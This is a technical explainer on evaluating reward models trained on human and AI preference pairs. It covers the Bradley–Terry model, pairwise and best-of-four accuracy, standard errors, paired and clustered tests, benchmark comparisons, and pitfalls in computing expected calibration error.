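# Measuring the accuracy and calibration of reward models on preference data

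## Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system chose between two responses to the same prompt. They then use its scores to train the language models that people talk to, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can reward correctness directly when a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that has unit tests. They use a learned score for tone and clarity because those have no such check.

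The scores for responses A and B also give a predicted probability that an annotator will prefer A. A reward model is accurate when it gives the higher score to the response annotators prefer, and calibrated when its probabilities match how often they prefer it. Because of how the scores are converted into probabilities, a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Where the pairs come from

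A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The first response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The second attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator chooses the first response.

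*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors, who each ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, so this was an efficient way to collect many comparisons in one sitting.

Newer datasets rely much more on AI judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public collections. People checked a small part of them under a strict protocol, with access to search engines and other tools. Language models relabelled many of the other pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and reward models helped sort the rest. The team trained eight reward models on the 26 million pairs that were kept.

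Some preference pairs need no judge. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution to a maths problem, and pairs in which only one response was written under an instruction, such as "respond in all lowercase". A few lines of code can check which response follows the instruction.

The form annotators fill in also matters. Anthropic's early form had eight grades, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint. Other forms have five grades, with a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the grades to chosen and rejected before training. Meta kept the strength of the preference as an extra term in the loss for Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale.

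The usual label records which response won one comparison. It contains no probability, so a figure like "73%" has to be estimated from many pairs, including pairs on which annotators would disagree.

### From two scores to a probability

The usual reward model is a language model with very few changes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default as adding a small linear layer that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues arrived at this design by removing the layer that turns the network's internal state into next-word predictions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) take the number from the last token of the text, which is still common. The network scores each response in a pair separately.

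Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$. The margin between A and B is $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$. To turn a margin into a probability, nearly all of this work uses a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In it every item has a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. If the score is the logarithm of the strength, then

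$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A margin of 1 gives a probability of $e/(e+1) = 2.72/3.72$, or 73%, and a margin of 2 gives $7.39/8.39$, or 88%. A margin of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of −1 gives 27%, since the two probabilities for a pair must add up to one. Each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Askell and colleagues fitted Elo scores to whole models with the same loss they used for reward models, and a lead of 100 Elo points on that scale means a 64% win rate.

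Training adjusts the network so that the labels it has seen become as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the observed label. This is the log loss (on held-out pairs it also serves as an evaluation metric). At a margin of 2 in favour of the chosen response the loss is 0.13, and at 0 it is 0.69. At a margin of 2 in favour of the rejected response it is 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. The slope of the loss has a simple reading too: the push on the margin equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rejected response. A pair that it already predicts at 88% gets a push of 0.12, and a pair that it has the wrong way round at the same confidence gets 0.88. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on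 the theory of deep learning, sums the procedure up as logistic regression on differences between rewards.

Developers usually make only one pass over the data because reward models overfit quickly. Ouyang and colleagues found that even one pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all their pairs together, since each response appeared in several pairs. When they instead put all the pairs from each prompt into a single training step, both accuracy and log loss on held-out data improved.

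### Shifting and stretching the scores

If a reward model scores two responses 3 and 2, the margin is 1 and the probability that the first is preferred is 73%. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither number, so the training loss stays the same. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. It shows that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same trained model under the usual RLHF objective.

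A score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to pick a zero point by hand, so they shifted their scores to make responses written by their own labellers average 0. The word "rejected" can also mislead, because a rejected response has lost to one particular rival and may still be good. *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from September 2026, reports that one of the Skywork reward models gave high positive scores to both chosen and rejected responses in a public dataset of chatbot comparisons.

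Doubling every score doubles the margin between the two responses in each pair. No margin changes sign, so the reward model still ranks the responses in every pair the same way, but every probability other than 50% changes.

| Margin | Probability | Probability after doubling all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

If annotators pick the higher-scoring response in 73% of a large set of pairs that all have a margin of 1, the reward model is 73% accurate and perfectly calibrated on those pairs. Doubling the scores leaves the accuracy at 73%, but the model now predicts 88%. The log loss rises from 0.58 to 0.66 per pair, and halving the original scores would also raise it, to 0.61. Training therefore pulls the scores towards the right scale, at least on the pairs in the training set. Accuracy, however high, does not show whether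 the scale stays right on new pairs.

### What developers do with the scores

Whether a wrong scale does harm depends on how the scores are used. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, so a distortion that preserves the order of the scores does no harm. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the language model on the selected responses. If it keeps the best response for each prompt, the order within each prompt is again enough. Lambert also describes a variant that pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the highest scores overall. In a small example with five prompts, one prompt supplies two of the five selected responses and another supplies none. I would trust this variant less because it compares scores across prompts, and the training loss doesn't constrain that comparison when the two responses in every pair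 answer the same prompt.

Training a policy, meaning the language model that learns from the scores, is less forgiving. The standard objective rewards high scores and charges a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal result:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error can absorb a uniform stretch without ever noticing it, but an uneven distortion, which stretches large margins more than small ones, changes the policy in a way that no choice of $\beta$ can undo.

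Published papers disagree on whether a reward model needs calibrated probabilities or only the correct order of responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that the order is enough for optimisation and that calibrated probabilities are a potentially harder target. Its experiments, with more than 12,000 runs, judge reward models by best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers training with a KL penalty instead. If two responses beat a good reference response with probability 99% and 99.9%, a person would hardly see a difference between them, but with $\beta = 1$, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better one by about 10. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability of beating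 the reference, the factor is 1.01, although both rewards put the responses in the same order. In the paper's experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed reward gave better policies than the raw one, so the order is not enough for this use.

Scale matters even more when a developer adds rewards together. In another example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats its reference with probability 90% on each of two properties, while a second response does so with probability 45% on one and 99% on the other. The raw margins add up to the same total for both responses. Doubling the reward model's scores for the second property puts the second response ahead by a factor of 11 in the odds, although neither reward model ranks any pair differently. Scale also matters, though less, in *Rufus-Air*, whose training run subtracts a length penalty from the reward. Doubling the scores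 would halve the weight of that penalty.

Data filtering can depend on only the sign of a reward model's margin or also on its size, and the Skywork pipeline includes both cases. At one stage, Liu and colleagues keep a pair without relabelling it if their reward model gives the chosen response a probability above 50%, which depends only on the margin's sign. At another stage, they search for new pairs similar to those their reward model finds hard. They retrieve eight similar pairs when the model's prediction is wrong, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, when it is right, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the chosen response. For a pair with a probability of 73%, they retrieve three similar pairs. Doubling the reward scores would raise that probability to 88% and reduce the number retrieved to one.

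### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Sun and colleagues derive it from one set of assumptions. They assume that each response has a fixed value for its prompt, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives Thurstone's older model, in which a margin of 1 means the higher-valued response is preferred with probability 84% instead of 73%. The order of the responses is the same under both models, so the choice between them affects only calibration.

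The data are also far sparser than in the settings for which statisticians built the Bradley–Terry model. A public chatbot leaderboard that Sun and colleagues cite had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, while a response in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison. The scores are usable only because a neural network generalizes from one text to similar texts. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, such a network recovers the true rewards up to an added constant under smoothness conditions and with enough comparisons.

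A single score per response cannot represent a cycle, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, attributes cycles to annotators judging pairs by different attributes; accuracy might decide one pair and tone the next. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) points out that cycles can also appear when every individual is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50% preference rate for each pair when the actual rate is 67%, and rescaling the scores leaves the prediction at 50%.

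Cyclic preferences are not the only ones that scores cannot reproduce. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce the preference probabilities if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score margin is about 1, so the model must predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, no set of scores matches all three frequencies, even though the preferences are not cyclic and a reward model can rank all three responses correctly. Meeting the condition also does not prove that the preferences reflect quality, because a consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats can satisfy it too.

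Some models don't have this limit. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes one that represents each response as a list of numbers and computes a preference from the two lists together, so that swapping the responses flips the preference's sign. On datasets of cyclic preferences, it was almost perfectly accurate and far more accurate than a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same small language model. This shows that the richer model can represent cycles, but not how often they occur in ordinary preference data. Scalar scores remain the common choice.

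The Bradley–Terry model also omits ties. It assumes that one response always wins, so a margin of 0 means each is predicted to win half the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two statistical models from the 1960s and 1970s that allow ties. The simpler one, by Rao and Kupper, requires a response to clear a threshold before it counts as the winner. With a threshold of 0.5 and two equal scores, each response wins 38% of the time and the remaining 24% are ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties but lists the lack of human-labelled preference datasets that contain them as a limitation.

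## Pairwise accuracy and its margin of error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. If $m_i$ is the margin between the chosen and the rejected response in pair $i$, then for $n$ pairs

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m_i>0] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[m_i=0]\Big).$$

Each pair counts as 1 if the model scores the preferred response higher, 0 if it scores that response lower, and ½ if the two scores are equal. Random scores give an accuracy of 50% on average.

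### Equal scores and tied labels

Giving half a point for equal scores is a convention that not everyone follows. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, counts a win only when the chosen response scores strictly higher. A broken model that gives every response the same score gets 0% under that rule, 50% with half points, and 100% if the code counts equal scores as wins.

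Tied scores are common when a chatbot rates each response from 1 to 10, but rare when scores have many decimal places. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the point among tied responses, so a correct response that ties for first with one other earns 0.5. Such fractions appear in about 2% of rows on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which holds item-by-item results for 188 models on that benchmark.

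If annotators call two responses equally good, neither is the chosen one, so accuracy is undefined for that pair. The simplest remedy is to drop tied pairs, but this leaves the test set with fewer close calls than the data it came from. Malik and colleagues instead wrote 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Their score for these prompts combines two tests. Every right answer has to outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers has to exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A model that scores "red" 5, "green" 1 and a wrong answer 0 passes the first test but fails the second.

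### Why there is no precision or recall

Errors on preference pairs don't divide naturally into false positives and false negatives, because "the first response is better" is a positive label only because of the order in which the two responses are stored. People who test spam filters report the two kinds of error separately because a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate if 95% of the mail is genuine.

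A symmetrised test set includes every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. Half the labels are then positive, and each pair the model gets wrong produces one false positive and one false negative. Precision, recall and accuracy are therefore equal, provided no pair has tied scores. The extra rows add no information, so 2,000 pairs stored in both orders still count as 2,000 observations when calculating the standard error.

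Simple rules that ignore a response's content can still beat 50%. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested a rule that always picks the longer response. It scored 44% on RewardBench and 42% on pairs made from RewardBench 2, so always picking the shorter response would score around 56% and 58%. These figures are better baselines than the 50% expected from random guessing.

### One good response against three bad ones

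RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except the one for ties, each prompt comes with one correct and three incorrect responses, and the reward model gets the point if it scores the correct one highest. Random scores give 25% accuracy, compared with 50% on a pairwise test, which leaves more room between chance and the best models.

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions people had asked chatbots. In the instruction-following domain, Malik and colleagues added a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and used a program to check which responses met it. In the factuality domain, two language models had to agree on which responses contained errors. Malik and colleagues checked every maths and safety item by hand.

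Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because the material is harder and partly because a model must win three comparisons per prompt instead of one. If those comparisons were independent, a model that is right on 90% of pairs would win all three on only 73% of prompts ($0.9^3 = 0.73$).

The three comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same score for the correct response. If that score is high, it helps in all three. With random scores, for example, each comparison is a coin flip, so independence would give $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$, but the correct response ranks first of four 25% of the time. Mistakes cluster further because some prompts are harder than others. At 90% pairwise accuracy, best-of-four accuracy can range from 70%, if no prompt has more than one mistake, to 90%, if every prompt with a mistake has all three comparisons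 wrong. It is about 78% if the four scores vary independently with normal noise of the same size.

Nandakishore measured pairwise and four-way accuracy on the same items, leaving out the ties domain. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model was right on 95.0% of the pairs and 87.6% of the four-way choices. If the three comparisons in each four-way choice were independent, the expected accuracy would be 85.7%; the normal-noise calculation gives 88%. The same model scored 97.6% on the first RewardBench, 10 points higher than on the newer benchmark. About 3 of those points came from harder pairs and about 7 from the four-way format.

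### The standard error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different accuracy. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the measured accuracy. For 75% on 2,000 pairs it is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/2000} = 0.0097$, or 0.97 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the accuracy is uncertain by about 1.9 points either way, from 73.1% to 76.9%. Halving that takes four times as many pairs.

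Scores on parts of a benchmark are much less certain than scores on the whole benchmark. The instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, and the best reward model scores 66.3% on it, with a margin of error of ±7 points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), with 767 to 1,074 pairs in each domain, reports margins of about ±3 points.

The formula breaks down when accuracy is near 100%. One subset of the first RewardBench has 28 easy pairs, and a model that gets them all right has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its accuracy is known exactly. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. With every pair correct, its lower limit is $n/(n+1.96^2)$, so 28 out of 28 gives an interval from 88% to 100%. For an accuracy of 75% on 2,000 pairs, the two methods agree to within a tenth of a percentage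 point.

None of this covers errors in the labels, which limit the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose models A and B score 75% and 73% on the same 2,000 pairs. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the intervals overlap. Comparing the two models' results on each pair is a better way to judge whether their accuracy differs than checking for overlap.

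| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,340 | 160 |
| A wrong | 120 | 380 |

On 1,720 pairs the models are both right or both wrong, and those pairs add nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the other 280, where A alone is right on 160 and B alone on 120. The difference is $(160-120)/2000$, or 2 points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{280 - 0.8}}{2000} = 0.0084,$$

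with $b = 160$ and $c = 120$. That is 0.84 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Someone who ignored the pairing would combine the two separate standard errors, get about 1.4 points, and end up with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7. The data are the same, but only the paired analysis shows that A is better on this kind of pair.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* uses McNemar's test, which is based on the same idea. If the models were equally good, each would be right in about 140 of the 280 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 8.4. A split of 160 to 120 is 2.4 standard deviations from even, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.7% of the time.

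Pairing helps because two reward models tend to fail on the same pairs. How much it helps depends on how often they disagree, meaning that only one of them is right, so a calculation of statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) has to include that rate. The legal paper gives a power above 99% for detecting a rise from 50% to 60% on its 373 pairs, which holds if the two models disagree on at most a fifth of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on half the pairs, and the power would be just under 80%. In the example with A and B, 2,000 pairs would detect a true difference of 2 points only about two times in three. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,700 pairs, or about 11,000 for a 1-point difference.

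*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors alongside each model's score. Readers can't calculate them from the scores alone. For leaderboards, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses paired tests to put a confidence interval on each model's rank.

### Pairs from the same conversation

All these formulas assume that pairs are independent, which is often untrue of preference data. When an InstructGPT labeller ranked nine responses, each response appeared in eight of the 36 resulting pairs. A reward model that scores one response far too high or too low can get all eight wrong. Pairs from successive turns of one conversation share a topic and much of their text, so an error in interpreting the request will probably cause the model to get several of them wrong.

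The remedy is to treat the conversation as the unit. With $c_i$ as the credit for pair $i$, the clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each conversation $g$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(c_i - \text{accuracy})\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose the 2,000 pairs come from 500 conversations with four pairs each. If the model always gets either all four right or all four wrong, the pairs carry only as much information as 500 independent observations. The standard error doubles to 1.9 points, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 3.8 points either way. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same conversation, the standard error is 1.3 points. The same formula works for a paired comparison of two models if the difference in credit replaces $c_i$ and the average difference replaces the accuracy.

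Nandakishore's figures give a rough estimate for real data. The Skywork model got 5.0% of the pairs wrong but failed on 12.4% of the prompts, so a failed prompt had 1.2 wrong pairs on average. This clustering of errors makes the true standard error roughly 10% to 20% larger than the simple formula gives. The correction can be much larger in other evaluations. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites clustered standard errors more than three times the naive ones when a test samples several answers to each question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

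A bootstrap estimates the same margin of error without a formula. It draws whole conversations at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs in each, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. Nandakishore uses 10,000 resamples and keeps all items with the same prompt together.

### Where current models stand

When Lambert and colleagues published the first RewardBench, the top open model in their results was ArmoRM, with an overall score of 89.0. In October 2026, Nandakishore reports 97.6% for the Skywork model, which leaves the benchmark little room to separate good models. RewardBench 2 still has room to do so, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists it as not saturated. Two other common tests are RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences in content, and JudgeBench, which focuses on objective correctness. Both compare responses in pairs, so random guessing would score 50%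 on average. The scores below come from *Skill-RM* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026).

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 65.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
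| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 67.7 | 53.2 |

One of the smallest models has the best score on RewardBench 2, 2 points ahead of a language-model judge that Malik and colleagues report at 82.1. The benchmark averages its six domains equally, so the small domains add a lot of noise. The standard error of the top score is about 1.1 points if the ties score behaves like an ordinary percentage, so confirming the lead would require a paired test.

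A model's rank also depends on the benchmark. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for third place in the table on RewardBench 2 but scores close to chance on several other tests, including 52% to 55% on three further sets that Wang, He and colleagues used. Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement between benchmarks among 17 reward models they had trained themselves, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between RewardBench 2 and four other tests. But those 17 included deliberately bad models, one of which scored 6% on RewardBench 2, and a few extreme cases tend to raise correlations. For models from other developers, scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less well. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

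### Testing models where they disagree most

Most pairs in a fixed test set can't separate two good reward models, since both get them right. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (January 2026) use only pairs on which two reward models disagree. They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, rewrote them to make them less likely to appear in the reward models' training data, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every response. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they picked, for every two reward models, the 10 response pairs on which the two models' score margins differed most.

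Ten models make 45 match-ups, so this produced 450 comparisons, compared with 10,000 for judging every pair of responses. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better. A reward model won a comparison if it agreed with the judge and its opponent did not. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the wins into a ranking.

The resulting ranking is very different from the ranking on RewardBench 2. The table covers the eight of the ten models for which Malik and colleagues or Wang, He and colleagues give a RewardBench 2 score.

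| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the judge on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |

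The top model on RewardBench 2 ranks last in the other column. Across these eight models, the rank correlation between the columns is −0.29, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the reversal. Luo and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with new prompts and responses, and most models kept their rank or moved by one place. When they instead picked 10 pairs per match-up at random, the rankings varied far more. The choice of judge also made little difference. On 200 of the contested pairs, three language-model judges agreed with one another about 95% of the time and with the majority of three human researchers 92.5% to 94.5% of the time.

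The test uses only contested pairs with extreme margins, so an agreement of 24.9% does not mean that the model is wrong on three quarters of ordinary pairs. On a contested pair, one reward model is usually right and the other wrong, so the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. A reward model can be right on 95% of pairs and still do badly on this test if its few mistakes have very large margins, because the procedure selects those pairs.

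Luo and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well some models handle unfamiliar prompts. Differing preferences for length may also contribute. In one of their published cases, about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, both responses correctly debunk the myth of mass suicide, but the Skywork model preferred the shorter response and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. Nandakishore's length rule showed that the correct responses in RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are more often the shorter ones. A reward model that favours brevity would therefore score higher on both benchmarks but lower with this judge.

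## Calibration error for preference pairs

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces its mathematical form to papers from 1967 and 1982.

### From a definition to a number

Take two responses A and B in a fixed order. Let $Y = 1$ if the annotator prefers A and $Y = 0$ if the annotator prefers B, and write $\hat p$ for the model's probability that $Y = 1$. The model is calibrated if, for every probability $p$ that it predicts,

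$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p.$$

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses this form. It follows *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which defines calibration for classifiers with any number of classes. There, $\hat p$ is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the answer it picks. With only two possible answers, confidence can't fall below 50%.

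Calibration applies to groups of pairs with the same prediction. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance that annotators prefer response A in each of 100 pairs. Annotators always prefer A in 50 of the pairs and prefer it 60% of the time in the other 50. The model is calibrated on the 100 pairs because annotators prefer A 80% of the time on average, even though 80% is wrong for every pair.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the two sides of the definition:

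$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p) - \hat p\,\big|\,\big].$$

The average runs over the predictions that the model makes, so common predictions count for more than rare ones. A test set doesn't give this quantity directly. Margins have many decimal places, so nearly every prediction occurs once, and a single label is either 0 or 1. Evaluators therefore sort the predictions into bins, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%, and compare averages:

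$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, $\bar y_m$ is the share of the bin with $Y = 1$, and $\bar p_m$ is the bin's average prediction. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. The result depends on the choice of bins, and the estimate tends to be too high on small test sets.

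ECE doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of 72.3% and an ECE of 14.5% on prompts and responses like those in training. The model's average confidence would be about 87% if it were too high throughout, or about 58% if it were too low throughout. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk applications, but a single bin with only a few pairs can determine its value.

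### When the chosen response always comes first

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response in one column and the rejected response in another. The simplest code uses $\sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$ as the prediction for each row. This is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins, so the label is 1 in every row. The ECE is then zero only if the model predicts 100% for every pair.

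Suppose a reward model gives one response in each of ten pairs an 80% probability of being preferred, and annotators prefer that response in eight of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on these pairs. If each pair is then ordered with the annotators' chosen response first, the model's predicted probability for the first response is 80% in the eight pairs it got right and 20% in the other two, where it gave 80% to the rejected response.

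| How the pairs are stored | Rows | Predicted | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response first | 8 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| Chosen response first | 2 | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| Both orders | 10 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Both orders | 10 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The naive ECE is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. When every pair appears in both orders, the ECE is 0.

Changing the bins doesn't help. With all labels equal to 1, the gap in each bin is 1 minus the bin's average prediction, so the weighted sum is always 1 minus the average probability of the chosen response. Overconfidence can lower this sum. Doubling all the scores in the example raises the 80% predictions to 94%, but the model is still right on only eight pairs out of ten. The naive ECE improves from 0.32 to 0.24, while the correct ECE worsens from 0 to 0.14.

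Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) describe a variant of this error in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, a comparison of public preference datasets. This variant takes the probability of the chosen response as the model's confidence, but compares it with whether the model picked the right response. The model is right whenever that probability exceeds 50%, so accuracy is 100% in every bin above 50% and 0% in every bin below. The ten pairs give an ECE of 0.20 this way. The error reaches zero only if every prediction is exactly 0% or 100%. A model that gave 0% to every chosen response would get a perfect score, even though it was certain and always wrong.

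### Two remedies

One remedy is to use the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence and compare it with accuracy, as Guo and colleagues do for classifiers. Shen and colleagues credit Pikus and colleagues with applying this method to reward models. In the example, the confidence is 80% for all ten pairs and the accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is 0.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose computing ECE on a symmetrised test set, which includes a second copy of each pair with the rejected response first and the label 0. They note that adding the copies takes five lines of code. *RewardUQ* uses this method for all its calibration metrics, including errors for upper and lower bounds on the predicted probabilities.

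The remedies give the same ECE. A symmetrised test set contains each pair in both orders. In the row that puts the model's favoured response first, the prediction is the model's confidence, and the label is 1 if the model is right and 0 otherwise. These rows make up the upper half of the probability scale and are the data that the first remedy uses. In the other row, the prediction is 1 minus the confidence and the label is reversed. The average prediction and the observed frequency in each lower bin are therefore 1 minus those in the matching upper bin, so the gap between them is the same size. Each half of the scale holds half the rows, so the ECE over all the rows equals the ECE over the upper half.

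This argument holds only if there is a bin boundary at 50%. With a single bin from 0% to 100%, a symmetrised test set has an average prediction of 50% and an observed frequency of 50%, so every model gets an ECE of zero. An odd number of equal bins causes a milder form of the problem. With 15 bins, the middle one runs from 47% to 53% and holds both copies of every pair with predictions in that range, so its gap is always zero. Ten equal bins avoid this because they have a boundary at 50%.

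Shuffling the two responses at random also keeps the labels from all being 1, but it adds noise. Suppose the response the model favours comes first in five of the ten pairs, and both of the model's mistakes are among those five. The observed frequency is then 60% where the model predicted 80%, and 0% where it predicted 20%, so the ECE is 0.20. Another shuffle would give a different figure. Including both orders removes this noise without further scoring, since the reward model has already scored both responses.

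### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the bins, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

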